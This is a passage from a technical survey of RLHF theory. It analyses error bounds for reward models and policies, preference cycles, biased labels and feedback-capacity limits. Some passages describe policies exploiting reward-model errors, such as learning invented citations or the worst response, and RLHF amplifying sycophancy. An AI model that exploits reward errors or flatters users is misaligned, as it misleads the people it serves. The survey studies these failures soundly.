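Tang and colleagues derive the most detailed bound of this kind, for a policy trained by RLHF. The developer wants to know the policy's true objective $J^*$, which is its average target score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, but she can only measure a substitute, $\hat J$. She draws $m$ prompts, samples $n$ responses (rollouts) to each, scores them with the learned reward model, and subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\ell = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. She clips each log-ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ so that a few extreme values don't dominate the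 average.

The measured value differs from the true one because the sample is finite, because the reward model is imperfect, and because clipping alters the penalty. The triangle inequality adds up the three effects. For a policy fixed before the developer draws the prompts, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J - J^*| \le (1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2mn}}\right) + \sqrt{C\,L} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big].$$

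The sampling term comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the prompts and once to the responses given the prompts. Each response contributes a score between 0 and 1 and a penalty between $-\beta\tau$ and $\beta\tau$, which explains the factor $1+2\beta\tau$.

In the reward-shift term, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the policy's responses relative to that distribution. (Tang and colleagues use $C$ for the square root of this coefficient.) In the earlier example of invented citations, $\sqrt C$ is 9 and the root-mean-square error is 0.08. Their product, 0.72, exactly equals the average overestimate after training because all of the reward model's errors fall on the responses that the policy came to favour. If the errors had fallen on other responses, the term would have been just as large but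 the overestimate would have been small.

The clipping term is the average amount that clipping removes, multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$, and 5% of responses have a log-ratio of 14 while the rest stay below 10. The term is then $0.05 \times 0.05 \times 4 = 0.01$.

Tang and colleagues also split the coverage coefficient to help developers diagnose a shift. They show that $\sqrt C$ is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy. In the earlier example of a shift towards medical questions, the prompt factor is 2.3. If the policy factor is smaller, the developer should collect labels on more medical questions before labels on newer responses. However, the policy factor depends on the single prompt on which the policy has moved furthest, so it may be a poor measure of the change on a typical prompt.

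### From 20 checkpoints to 4 billion parameters

The fixed-policy theorem does not apply when the developer uses the same prompts to choose the policy. For this case, Tang and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes theorem that holds for every posterior $Q$ over policies. It replaces $\ln(4/\delta)$ in the sampling term with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(8/\delta)$ and averages the other two terms over $Q$.

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints during training and uses 10,000 new prompts to pick the best one, with one response per prompt from each checkpoint. If the prior gives every checkpoint the same probability, the KL divergence is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor $1+2\beta\tau$ is 2 and the two square roots are equal, so the sampling term is

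$$2 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20+\ln 160}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.080.$$

For a single checkpoint chosen in advance, the fixed-policy theorem gives 0.059. Scores range from 0 to 1, so both values are informative.

The result is very different if the developer trains all the policy's weights on those prompts. Tang and colleagues approximate the late stage of training by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise pushes the weights away from an optimum and the slope of the loss pulls them back. The weights then follow a Gaussian distribution, which serves as the posterior. Suppose that the prior is also Gaussian, with the same centre, and that the posterior is a tenth as wide in every direction. Each weight then adds

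$$\tfrac12\big(0.01 - 1 + \ln 100\big) \approx 1.8 \text{ nats}$$

to the KL divergence. A policy with 4 billion weights has a divergence of 7.2 billion nats, and the sampling term rises to about 2,400.

The term is below 1 only if the divergence is below about 1,250 nats. That would require the posterior's variance to match the prior's to within about 0.1% in a typical direction, even if training had not moved the centre. Tang and colleagues' published formula is looser still, because it replaces the loss's curvature in each direction with the largest curvature in any direction. If the typical curvature is a thousandth of the largest, this substitution adds another 3.5 nats per weight.

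A developer can avoid the problem by evaluating the finished policy on prompts held out from training. The fixed-policy theorem then applies, however many weights the policy has.

### Policy-dependent responses and a missing logarithm

The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem has two gaps, which matter little for the 20 checkpoints but more for a continuous posterior.

One gap in the proof is that, after averaging over policies drawn from the prior, it applies Markov's inequality as if all policies shared one random sample of responses, when each policy generates its own. The argument works if the developer treats the responses of all the policies as one large random draw. With 20 checkpoints, she samples 10,000 responses from each, or 200,000 in total. She cannot reuse one checkpoint's responses to evaluate the other 19. With a continuous posterior, she needs a device like the Gumbel-max construction,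 which produces every policy's responses from shared noise.

The other gap concerns the parameter $\lambda$ in Catoni's bound, which the developer must choose before seeing the data. Tang and colleagues pick the best $\lambda$ for each posterior after seeing the data, but their theorem lacks the logarithm of $\sqrt m$ that appears in McAllester's form. Adding this term raises the result for the 20 checkpoints from 0.080 to 0.098.

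The example does not need this correction. Whichever checkpoint the developer picks, the KL divergence is $\ln 20$, so she can calculate the best $\lambda$ in advance. She can also avoid both gaps by applying the fixed-policy theorem to each checkpoint with a failure probability of $\delta/20$. This gives 0.077, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes result.

### Where to clip and how many responses to sample

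A higher clipping threshold $\tau$ increases the sampling term but reduces the clipping term. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of the two square roots in the fixed-policy theorem. Raising $\tau$ by one unit adds $2\beta\alpha$ to the sampling term and subtracts $\beta$ times the share of responses still above the threshold from the clipping term. These effects balance when that share equals $2\alpha$, so the developer should clip the most extreme $2\alpha$ of log-ratios. With one response per prompt, this is 5.9% of them for 10,000 prompts and 0.6% for a million.

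The rule gives the most accurate measurement of the objective that the bound can guarantee, but it does not account for how clipping affects the policy. It would clip 26% of the responses in a training batch of 512 prompts. With 35 prompts or fewer, it sets the threshold to zero, which removes the KL penalty, so nothing would keep the trained policy near the responses that the annotators saw. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems treat $\tau$ as fixed, so a threshold chosen from the evaluation sample is only a heuristic without further arguments. A developer could choose it from a separate batch instead.

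They derive further rules for the number of responses per prompt. If only responses cost anything, one response per prompt is best. With a budget of 10,000 responses, for instance, using 2,500 prompts with four responses each raises the sampling term from 0.059 to 0.089. But the model must process each prompt before it can respond, and it can reuse that work for further responses to the same prompt. If processing a prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, the best number is

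$$n^* = \max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

If a developer asks for short summaries of long documents, a prompt might cost eight times as much as a response, and the rule then gives four responses per prompt. In ordinary chat, generating a response usually costs more than the prompt, so the rule gives one.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation both between prompts and among responses to the same prompt. A refined rule uses the actual variances. If $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance among responses to the same prompt and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the prompts' average scores, the best number of responses per prompt is about $\sqrt{(c_p/c_r)(\sigma_r^2/\sigma_p^2)}$, or 1 if that is larger. If prompts and responses cost the same and $\sigma_r^2$ is nine times $\sigma_p^2$, the refined rule gives three responses per prompt, while the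 original rule gives one. A pilot sample reveals both variances, so the refined rule is the better guide.

Neither rule covers training. Liu and colleagues describe a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO therefore needs more than one response per prompt, and the bound has no term for the benefit of the additional responses.

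The theorem's sampling term is also loose compared with the error calculated from the scores' actual variance. If the scores, after subtracting the penalty, have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 10,000 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.003. An ordinary 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.006 on either side, a tenth of the 0.059 that the theorem allows. A developer who compared the theorem's terms directly might collect more prompts when the reward model was the larger source of error. The measured standard error is a better figure than the sampling term for ranking the sources of error.

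Tang and colleagues give only general advice on preference labels, which is to improve the reward model on its training distribution and to collect labels closer to the responses that the policy now produces. They derive no rule for how many labels to buy, but their coverage coefficient $C$ implies a simple one. If a share $s$ of the labelled responses comes from the current policy, on the prompts in use, no response can be more than $1/s$ times as likely under the policy as in the labelled data, so $C$ is at most $1/s$. Taking 10% of the labelled responses from the current policy therefore limits $\sqrt C$ to 3.2, however far that policy has moved from the reference. The limit holds only until the developer trains the policy further.

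### A divergence summed over comparisons

The theorem that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 leads to different advice, which is to keep a reward model's hidden variables close to a prior. Their model, VRM (variational reward modelling), infers distributions over the weights $w$ of the objectives and the features $z$ of each response, and calculates the score from $w$ and $z$ alone. For comparison $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the sum of three KL divergences from the prior, for the weights, the preferred response's features and the rejected response's features. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

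$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m \kappa_i + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac52\ln m + 8}{2m-1}}.$$

If $\kappa_i$ averages $\bar\kappa$, the penalty tends to $\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$ as the dataset grows. A 10-point gap would require an average of 0.02 nats per comparison. Shifting one feature of one response by a fifth of its prior standard deviation would use all 0.02 nats.

The bound can never fall below 50%, so it is uninformative for any dataset or architecture. The prior treats the two responses in a pair alike, so hidden variables drawn from it would pick the wrong response at least half the time. To reach a training error of $\hat R$ below one half, the inferred distributions must differ from the prior by an average of at least $2(\tfrac12-\hat R)^2$ nats. The penalty is then at least $\tfrac12 - \hat R$, and adding the training error gives a total of at least one half. With a training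 error of 25%, for example, the average divergence is at least 0.13 nats and the bound is at least 50.6%.

McAllester's theorem, on which the proof relies, also does not cover this use. The theorem requires the same distribution over prediction rules for every comparison, but in VRM the distribution over hidden variables changes with each comparison's text. Once the weights and features have definite values, the prediction no longer depends on the text, so those values are not a prediction rule. The appendix calculates the divergence for one comparison, but the last line of the proof contains a sum over all comparisons that no earlier step justifies.

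A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Suppose each response has a single feature, which is also its score. A large network memorises the training data. It centres the feature at 0.5 for each preferred response and at −0.5 for each rejected one, with a standard deviation of 1. On every new comparison, it swaps the two centres. The training error is 24% and the divergence is 0.25 nats per comparison, so the bound tends to 59%, but the true error is 76%.

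This theorem omits the network's weights. A valid theorem would place the prior and posterior on those weights and treat the hidden variables as noise in the network's predictions. The divergence between the prior and posterior would then not have to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Besides measuring accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained policies against VRM and against an ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, VRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 39.8% to 50.4% with one base model but lowered it from 55.3% to 52.0% with another. It improved the win rate on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, with both. GPT-4 had labelled the training comparisons, so these results concern a language model's preferences, not people's. Removing the method's extra supervision of the weights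 $w$ made little difference to accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not report a test without the KL terms, the part of the method that the theorem gives a reason to include.

### Stability and the speed of learning many values

Other researchers have analysed the training procedure itself. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, which Li, Yi and co-authors released in January 2026, uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training record is replaced and the model is retrained. If the loss on any new case changes by at most $\gamma$, the expected generalisation gap is at most $\gamma$. This approach needs no prior or posterior, but it requires a proof that the training procedure is stable.

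According to Tang and colleagues, the paper assumes a linear reward (a weighted sum of fixed features) and an exact KL penalty. A linear reward fits when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final scoring layer, but fine-tuning the whole network changes the features. Tang and colleagues allow any reward model and a clipped, estimated penalty, but they take the reward model's error $L$ as given, and nobody can observe it.

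Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study how the variety of values in a dataset affects DPO. They follow each comparison's margin, the difference between the implicit scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If training changes only the last layer and each response is a single token, the margin $r_j$ of comparison $j$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\,s_{ij}\,g_i^{\top}g_j,$$

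where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $g_i$ is the model's internal representation of prompt $i$. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if the two comparisons have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if they share no tokens. A developer can calculate this sum and see which comparisons reinforce one another and which cancel out.

To get an error bound, they assume that the data contain $k$ values, such as risk aversion. Each value has one cluster of statements that fit it and one of statements that conflict with it, with $q$ examples per cluster. The clusters for different values lie in perpendicular directions. At a particular early point in training, the error on new examples is then at most

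$$2kq^2e^{-q/45}.$$

With ten values and 875 examples per cluster, this is 5.5%. Doubling the number of values requires about 35 more examples per cluster, so the required number grows roughly with the logarithm of $k$. Im and Li conclude that the number of examples per value *must* grow this way, but an upper bound shows only that this growth is enough.

The guarantee holds only with probability 1 minus a failure term. For ten values and 875 examples, the failure term is at least 170 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The term falls below 5% only with at least 184,000 examples per cluster, or 3.7 million in total. The theorem also requires the spread within each cluster to be at most $1/(32\sqrt q)$ in every direction, a limit that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Real clusters have a fixed spread, so the theorem stops applying beyond some number of examples.

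Its assumptions about direction are easier to defend. Im and Li measured how the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B internally represents statements about different personality traits. After they subtracted a component common to all the statements, different traits were nearly perpendicular. They then trained the model by DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. For a fixed number of training steps, the margins grew more slowly with more traits, as the theory predicts, even when all layers were trained. In three language models, the test error was nearly linear in the number of traits, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. These results suggest that a developer with more varied data should train for longer. They do not test the logarithmic rule, which would require also varying the number of examples per trait.

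### Choosing comparisons by the smallest eigenvalue

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim for a bound that developers can compute and use to choose new comparisons. Many earlier bounds depend on the complexity of the class of reward functions or on the unknown best parameters. Chen and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameters $\hat\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$.

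For each comparison, let $v_i$ be the gradient of the score difference with respect to the parameters. It records which parameters affect the prediction for that pair. Averaging the products $v_i v_i^{\top}$ gives a matrix $\Sigma$. For a linear reward with $d$ parameters, the simplest case of their theorem is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \frac1\zeta\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)}+2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

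where the subscript means that the distance counts each direction according to how much the comparisons test it. The number $\zeta$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the permitted score differences. If these can reach 5, $1/\zeta$ is about 150. The resulting shortfall of the policy is at most a constant times this distance divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

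The eigenvalue $\alpha$ measures how well the comparisons test the least-tested direction in parameter space. If $\alpha$ is zero, some change in the parameters has no first-order effect on any comparison, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is then vacuous. $\alpha$ is always zero when the parameters outnumber the comparisons, because $m$ comparisons can test at most $m$ independent directions. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on 60,000 comparisons leaves more than 99.99% of directions untested. An output bias would also make $\alpha$ zero, since adding a constant to every score changes no comparison.

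The bound has no explicit measure of class complexity, but the number of parameters $d$ plays much the same role. For neural networks, the theorem also requires limits on the reward's derivatives and a sufficiently large dataset, but it does not specify how large. A second theorem evaluates $\Sigma$ at the learned parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer can at least compute $\alpha$ for a small model.

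This leads to a rule for collecting data, which is to choose the new pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an 84-parameter reward model. They labeled 10,000 comparisons with the simulator's reward function and trained on 100 of them, which gave 73.4% accuracy on the whole set. Adding 50 random samples raised accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen by the rule raised it to 96.4%. The policy trained against the reward model that used the rule's samples also came closer to one trained on the true reward.

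The improvement is large, but even the first 100 comparisons in the test outnumbered the parameters, whereas large reward models have more parameters than comparisons. The rule might still help a developer who freezes a language model and trains a final layer with a few thousand weights. It would choose comparisons that test neglected combinations of features, but human labels would be noisier than the simulator's.

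### Comparing responses with a common beginning

Qiu and colleagues focus on the pattern of comparisons. Annotators usually compare responses that a model generated independently, but here the responses to a prompt form a tree. The model writes several first segments, continues each in several ways, and keeps branching until the responses are complete. With three branches at each of three stages, the tree contains 27 responses and 351 possible pairs, many of which share a beginning.

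Qiu and colleagues represent what the reward model has learned as a network whose nodes are responses. Some links join responses that an annotator has compared. Others join responses whose rewards are already related in the pretrained model, for example because their meanings are similar. To compare two responses that no annotator has compared, the reward model must combine evidence along a path between them. The result is less certain when the path is longer or noisier, so the network shows where collecting another comparison would help. The analysis assumes that a trained reward model combines this evidence almost optimally, an assumption they justify by analogy.

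Under these assumptions, tree-shaped data reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to order $\ln N/\ln\ln N$ for $N$ comparisons. Ignoring unknown constants, the factor is 4.6 for 60,000 comparisons and 5.3 for a million. In experiments on three language tasks, the tree method won 65% of the time on average against baseline methods and needed less annotated data.

A standard PAC-Bayes bound could not have justified this design. All pairs from one tree share a prompt and are dependent, so the bound would count them as a single record. Qiu and colleagues use this dependence to carry information from one pair to another. Planning feedback by the standard count can therefore lead to collecting the wrong data, even though that count is the safe choice for a guarantee.

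### Which recommendations researchers have tested

Tang and colleagues report no experiments, so their recommendations rest on the bound alone. The other proposals have some experimental support, but often for the whole method rather than for the quantity in the theorem.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Evidence beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clip a share $2\alpha$ of the log-ratios | Tang and colleagues | None |
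| Sample one response per prompt unless prompts are costly | Tang and colleagues | None |
| Collect labels near the current policy | Tang and colleagues | None of their own |
| Keep hidden variables near a prior | Liu and colleagues | The whole method raised accuracy; no separate test of the KL terms |
| Add examples per value as the number of values grows | Im and Li | More values slowed learning; the logarithmic rate is untested |
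| Choose pairs that raise the smallest eigenvalue | Chen and colleagues | A large gain for an 84-parameter reward model |
| Compare responses that share a beginning | Qiu and colleagues | An average win rate of 65% on three language tasks |

A developer could test the rules on clipping and sampling, as rules for measurement, without paying for human labels. She could score a million responses once with the learned reward model, which would give an almost exact value for the objective. She could then draw many smaller samples with different clipping thresholds and numbers of responses per prompt, and see which settings came closest to that value for the same amount of computation.

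The advice to collect labels near the current policy takes more work to test. The developer would have to train two reward models on equal numbers of labels, one of them with labels for the newer responses, and then train a policy against each. People would have to compare the results, because neither reward model can be used to evaluate them.

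## The view that the largest errors lie outside these bounds

A developer who follows all of this advice can still end up with a policy that people dislike. More comparisons only improve her estimate of how annotators choose. Their choices may not fit any set of scores, or may differ from what people want. A policy trained with a reward model that is almost always right can also do badly. Sceptics argue that these errors are larger than the ones that shrink with more data.

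### Preferences that no scores can fit

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each preference equal the difference between two scores. The three differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The annotators' log-odds add up to 3, so no scores can reproduce them.

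Wills and colleagues measure such failures by the triangle-curl. If $f^*(y,y')$ is the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the three responses are independent draws for the same prompt, the triangle-curl is

$$\mathcal I = \mathbb E\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

As long as annotators are never unanimous, it is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits their preferences.

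In the example, the lowest Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69, which comes from giving all three responses the same score. A model that knows the true probabilities has a loss of 0.58, so the excess is 0.11. More data or computing power would not reduce this excess. Equal scores amount to guessing, which is right 50% of the time. The best ranking, such as A above B above C, is right 73% of the time on two pairs and 27% on the third, an average of 58%. An unrestricted model could reach 73%. The accuracy shortfall is therefore 23 points for equal scores and 15 for the best ranking. The calibration inequality limits the shortfall to $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss, which is 47 points here.

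Wills and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess loss is at most $\mathcal I/24$ plus a term for the limits of the network. In the example, independent draws give the same response twice in a third of pairs, so $\mathcal I$ is 2 and the upper bound is 0.083. This is fairly tight, since the true excess over all pairs is 0.074. Their lower bound is $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$, where all predicted and true preference probabilities are at least $\delta$. For a network with scores clipped to between −5 and 5, $\delta$ must be under 0.00005. The lower bound is then below one billionth, so the theorem proves that some excess loss is unavoidable but not that it is large.

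A positive triangle-curl also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, all 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two preferences would predict 88% for the third, so the triangle-curl is positive and the excess loss is about 0.011. But the ranking A, B, C still has the best possible accuracy.

For a network trained on $n$ comparisons, the finite-sample theorem separates three sources of excess loss. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is at most

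$$\underbrace{C_2\,(L_0N_0)^{-4\beta/d}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\mathcal I}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n + 2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Here $L_0$ and $N_0$ set the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $\beta$ (at most 1) measures how smooth the best scores are. $C_2$ is a constant and $M$ is the largest possible loss. $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network's scores can match random signs.

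The first term vanishes as the network grows, but very slowly for text. With 1,000 input dimensions and $\beta = 1$, halving it requires multiplying $L_0N_0$ by about $10^{75}$. The estimation term, $8\,\mathfrak R_n$, is uninformative for a large network. If scores range from −1 to 1 and the network can fit any labels, this term is 8, whereas guessing has an excess loss of at most 0.69. The theorem is useful for separating the causes of error, but the total bound is vacuous for the models that developers use.

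A PAC-Bayes bound does cover misspecification, however, because it limits the total error rate. In the cycle, even the best ranking is wrong on about 42% of a large training set, so the bound's first term includes the structural error. The bound doesn't separate the 27 points due to disagreement among annotators from the 15 points due to the scores, so a developer might wrongly conclude that all 42 points are noise.

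### Where cycles come from and how common they are

When a developer pools annotators' choices, the combined preferences can form a cycle even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best ranking is 56% accurate, although 67% is attainable, and the excess loss is 0.057. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the shares of annotators holding each preference can add up to at most 200%. In the earlier example they add up to 219%, so some annotators must contradict themselves.

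*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same cycle to show how a reward model's features affect the problem. It splits the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, from responses that the features don't distinguish, and an agreement cost, from preferences that no scores can fit. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the cycle averages out to an even split, because A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time. The whole excess of 0.057 is then embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the whole excess is agreement cost.

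Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. In all three, agreement cost rose with the number of feature dimensions, which is direct evidence that scores do not fit pooled human preferences exactly. They also report that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and conclude that richer features can hurt. Cycles alone cannot cause this loss to rise, because a reward model can reproduce the old scores if the richer features keep every distinction that the poorer ones make, as the theory assumes. Any rise must therefore come from imperfect fitting or limited data.

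Most evidence on how often preferences form cycles is about language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, includes a test of three AI judges, whose choices formed cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases. Noise alone could explain these rates, since a judge choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controls for noise and still finds significant cycles in every combination of model and dataset tested. In one cycle, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These results matter for developers who use AI labellers, but they don't show how often people's preferences form cycles.

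Suppose one in ten sets of three responses formed a cycle as strong as the first example, and scores fitted all the other sets. The best ranking would then lose about 1.5 points of accuracy. That is much less than the 14 points that even a 428-byte update adds to a PAC-Bayes bound from 60,000 comparisons. Misspecification would have to be far more common to be the largest error.

Changing the mix of pairs that annotators compare is a covariate shift, and it can change which response the model puts first even when nobody's preferences have changed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores with the smallest KL divergence from the true preferences, averaged over the pairs that annotators happened to compare. In the first cycle, if annotators compare A with B twice as often as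 each of the other pairs, the best scores put A 0.37 above B, with C halfway between. If B with C is the frequent pair instead, B comes first.

### Labels that differ from what people want

All these results treat the annotators' choices as the standard of correctness. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the worse response is more persuasive, such as a confident answer that gets the physics of the sky wrong, and annotators usually choose it. In the other pairs, annotators have a 90% chance of choosing the response people really want. The model that best predicts the labels picks the more popular response in every pair, so it prefers the worse response in a fifth of them.

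| How often annotators pick the persuasive response | Best model's error on new labels | Its error against what people want |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

Annotators' mistakes average out if they are misled by the persuasive response less than half the time, but if they are misled more often, extra labels only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The model in the second row has the lower error on labels and would get the better PAC-Bayes bound, but it serves people worse.

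*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user. When a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, its reward favours agreement on average only if the average log-odds that annotators pick an agreeing response over a disagreeing one is positive. This average can be negative even when annotators pick the agreeing response most of the time. If they pick it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because it endorses something dangerous, they pick agreement in 54% of choices overall. The average log-odds is still −0.09, so the reward slightly favours disagreement on average.

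Working conditions can also bias labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort the labels, and whether the distortion persists through reward modelling. If most raters tire in the same way late in a session, collecting more labels from similar sessions would not remove the bias.

Even unbiased comparisons leave some facts about people undetermined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that pairwise labels cannot identify the types of annotator behind them. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's last choice in the first population, while it is last for a third of people in the second. A developer who wants to avoid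 giving anyone their least favourite response needs to know which population she has. She could find out by asking each annotator to rank all three.

### Cao's feedback channel and its error floor

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) tries to turn limits on human judgment into a lower bound on error. What a person wants, $U$, produces an internal judgment, $H$, which produces the observed feedback, $Y$. Each step can lose information. The capacity $C$ limits the mutual information between $U$ and $Y$, which measures how much the feedback reduces uncertainty about what the person wants.

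Suppose there are $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own right action. The right action has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and any other has a loss of at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. Choosing an action then amounts to guessing the target. Fano's inequality limits how often a guess can be right when the feedback carries little information. With $C$ in bits, the average loss is at least

$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right).$$

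With 1,024 targets, a capacity of 3 bits, and a loss of 0 for the right action and 1 for any other, the floor is $1-4/10 = 0.6$. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the loss below the floor.

That conclusion depends on the learner receiving only one feedback signal about each target. Two independent signals about the same target can carry up to 6 bits, which lowers the floor to 0.3, and three signals lower it to zero. In Cao's model, extra training examples concern new targets, which resembles an assistant having to work out what each new user wants from a single reaction. Preference training, however, usually assumes that thousands of comparisons reflect the same underlying preferences, so their information can accumulate.

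Repeated feedback does not remove the floor if the information is lost before the person gives any feedback. If a person forms one mistaken judgment $H$ and reports it many times, the reports together carry no more information about $U$ than $H$ does. The same applies when annotators share a misconception. Cao's argument is therefore strongest for shared bias and weak for independent mistakes.

The floor also depends on how one counts errors. For a single choice between two responses, $M$ is 2 and the floor is zero. For a ranking of ten responses, with the loss equal to the share of pairs in the wrong order, Cao's construction sets $\Delta$ at 1/45, because two different rankings may disagree on only one of 45 pairs. With 3 bits of capacity, the floor is 1.8%. A smaller set of very different rankings might give a higher floor.

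### Why the capacity form of the upper bound does not shrink

Cao pairs the lower bound with a PAC-Bayes upper bound, which resembles McAllester's theorem without the logarithm of $\sqrt m$. The two bounds concern the same risk only if the training data come from the mixture of $M$ targets used in the lower bound and the training loss equals the expected true loss given the feedback, $\mathbb E[\ell(U,a)\mid Y,S]$, where $a$ is the action and $S$ is the context. To compute this loss, a developer would have to know how feedback relates to what people want. Label bias is hard to measure because measuring it requires the same knowledge.

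Cao also allows an ordinary observable loss $\tilde\ell$ if constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E[\ell(U,a)\mid Y,S] \le \alpha\,\tilde\ell(Y,S,a)+\beta$$

for every action, context and signal. The upper bound on the true risk is then $\alpha$ times the PAC-Bayes bound, plus $\beta$. In the example of persuasive responses, an action that matches a misleading label has an observable loss of 0 and a true loss of 1. This forces $\beta$ to be at least 1, however rare such pairs are, and the bound becomes vacuous.

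To connect the upper bound to capacity, Cao limits the average KL divergence by

$$m\,C + m\,I(U;S) + \rho + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta)\,\|\,Q\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $C$ is now in nats. The other terms cover what the context reveals about the target, what the model learns about the labels beyond their targets, and the difference between the average posterior $p(\theta)$ and the prior $Q$. As in the VRM theorem, the divergence grows in proportion to the data, so the first term adds $\sqrt{C/2}$ to the bound however large the dataset. For a capacity of 3 bits, that is 1.02, which is vacuous. A 10-point allowance would require a capacity of at most 0.03 bits per signal, and the floor for 1,024 targets would then be about 0.9.

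The bound is no more useful for two-way choices. Suppose each target is equally likely to be either response and the feedback identifies it correctly 73% of the time. The feedback then carries 0.11 nats, which gives an allowance of 24 points. Adding this to the lowest attainable error, 27%, gives just over 50%. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound can still shrink with more data if the measured KL divergence grows more slowly than the dataset, as it does when a developer fixes the length of the compressed file. Replacing that divergence with the channel's capacity loses this advantage. Cao leaves the measurement of human feedback capacity to future work, so neither end of the interval yet has a value for a real preference dataset.

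### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

A policy can be bad even when the labels reflect exactly what people want and the reward model's average error is tiny. This can happen if the error falls on rare responses that the policy learns to produce, as with the invented citations.

Suppose scores for the responses to one prompt lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model's average error over the responses in the data is at most $\epsilon$. If the worst response makes up a share of at most $\epsilon$ of the data, the reward model can give it the top score and still meet this limit. The policy with the highest learned score then always produces the worst response. But if every response makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, no single score can be wrong by more than $\epsilon/p$, so the policy with the highest learned score falls short of the best one by at most $2\epsilon/p$. With 10,000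 equally common responses, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.000005. For text, $p$ is far smaller because there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. This guarantee is therefore useless for text without assumptions about how errors on similar responses are related.

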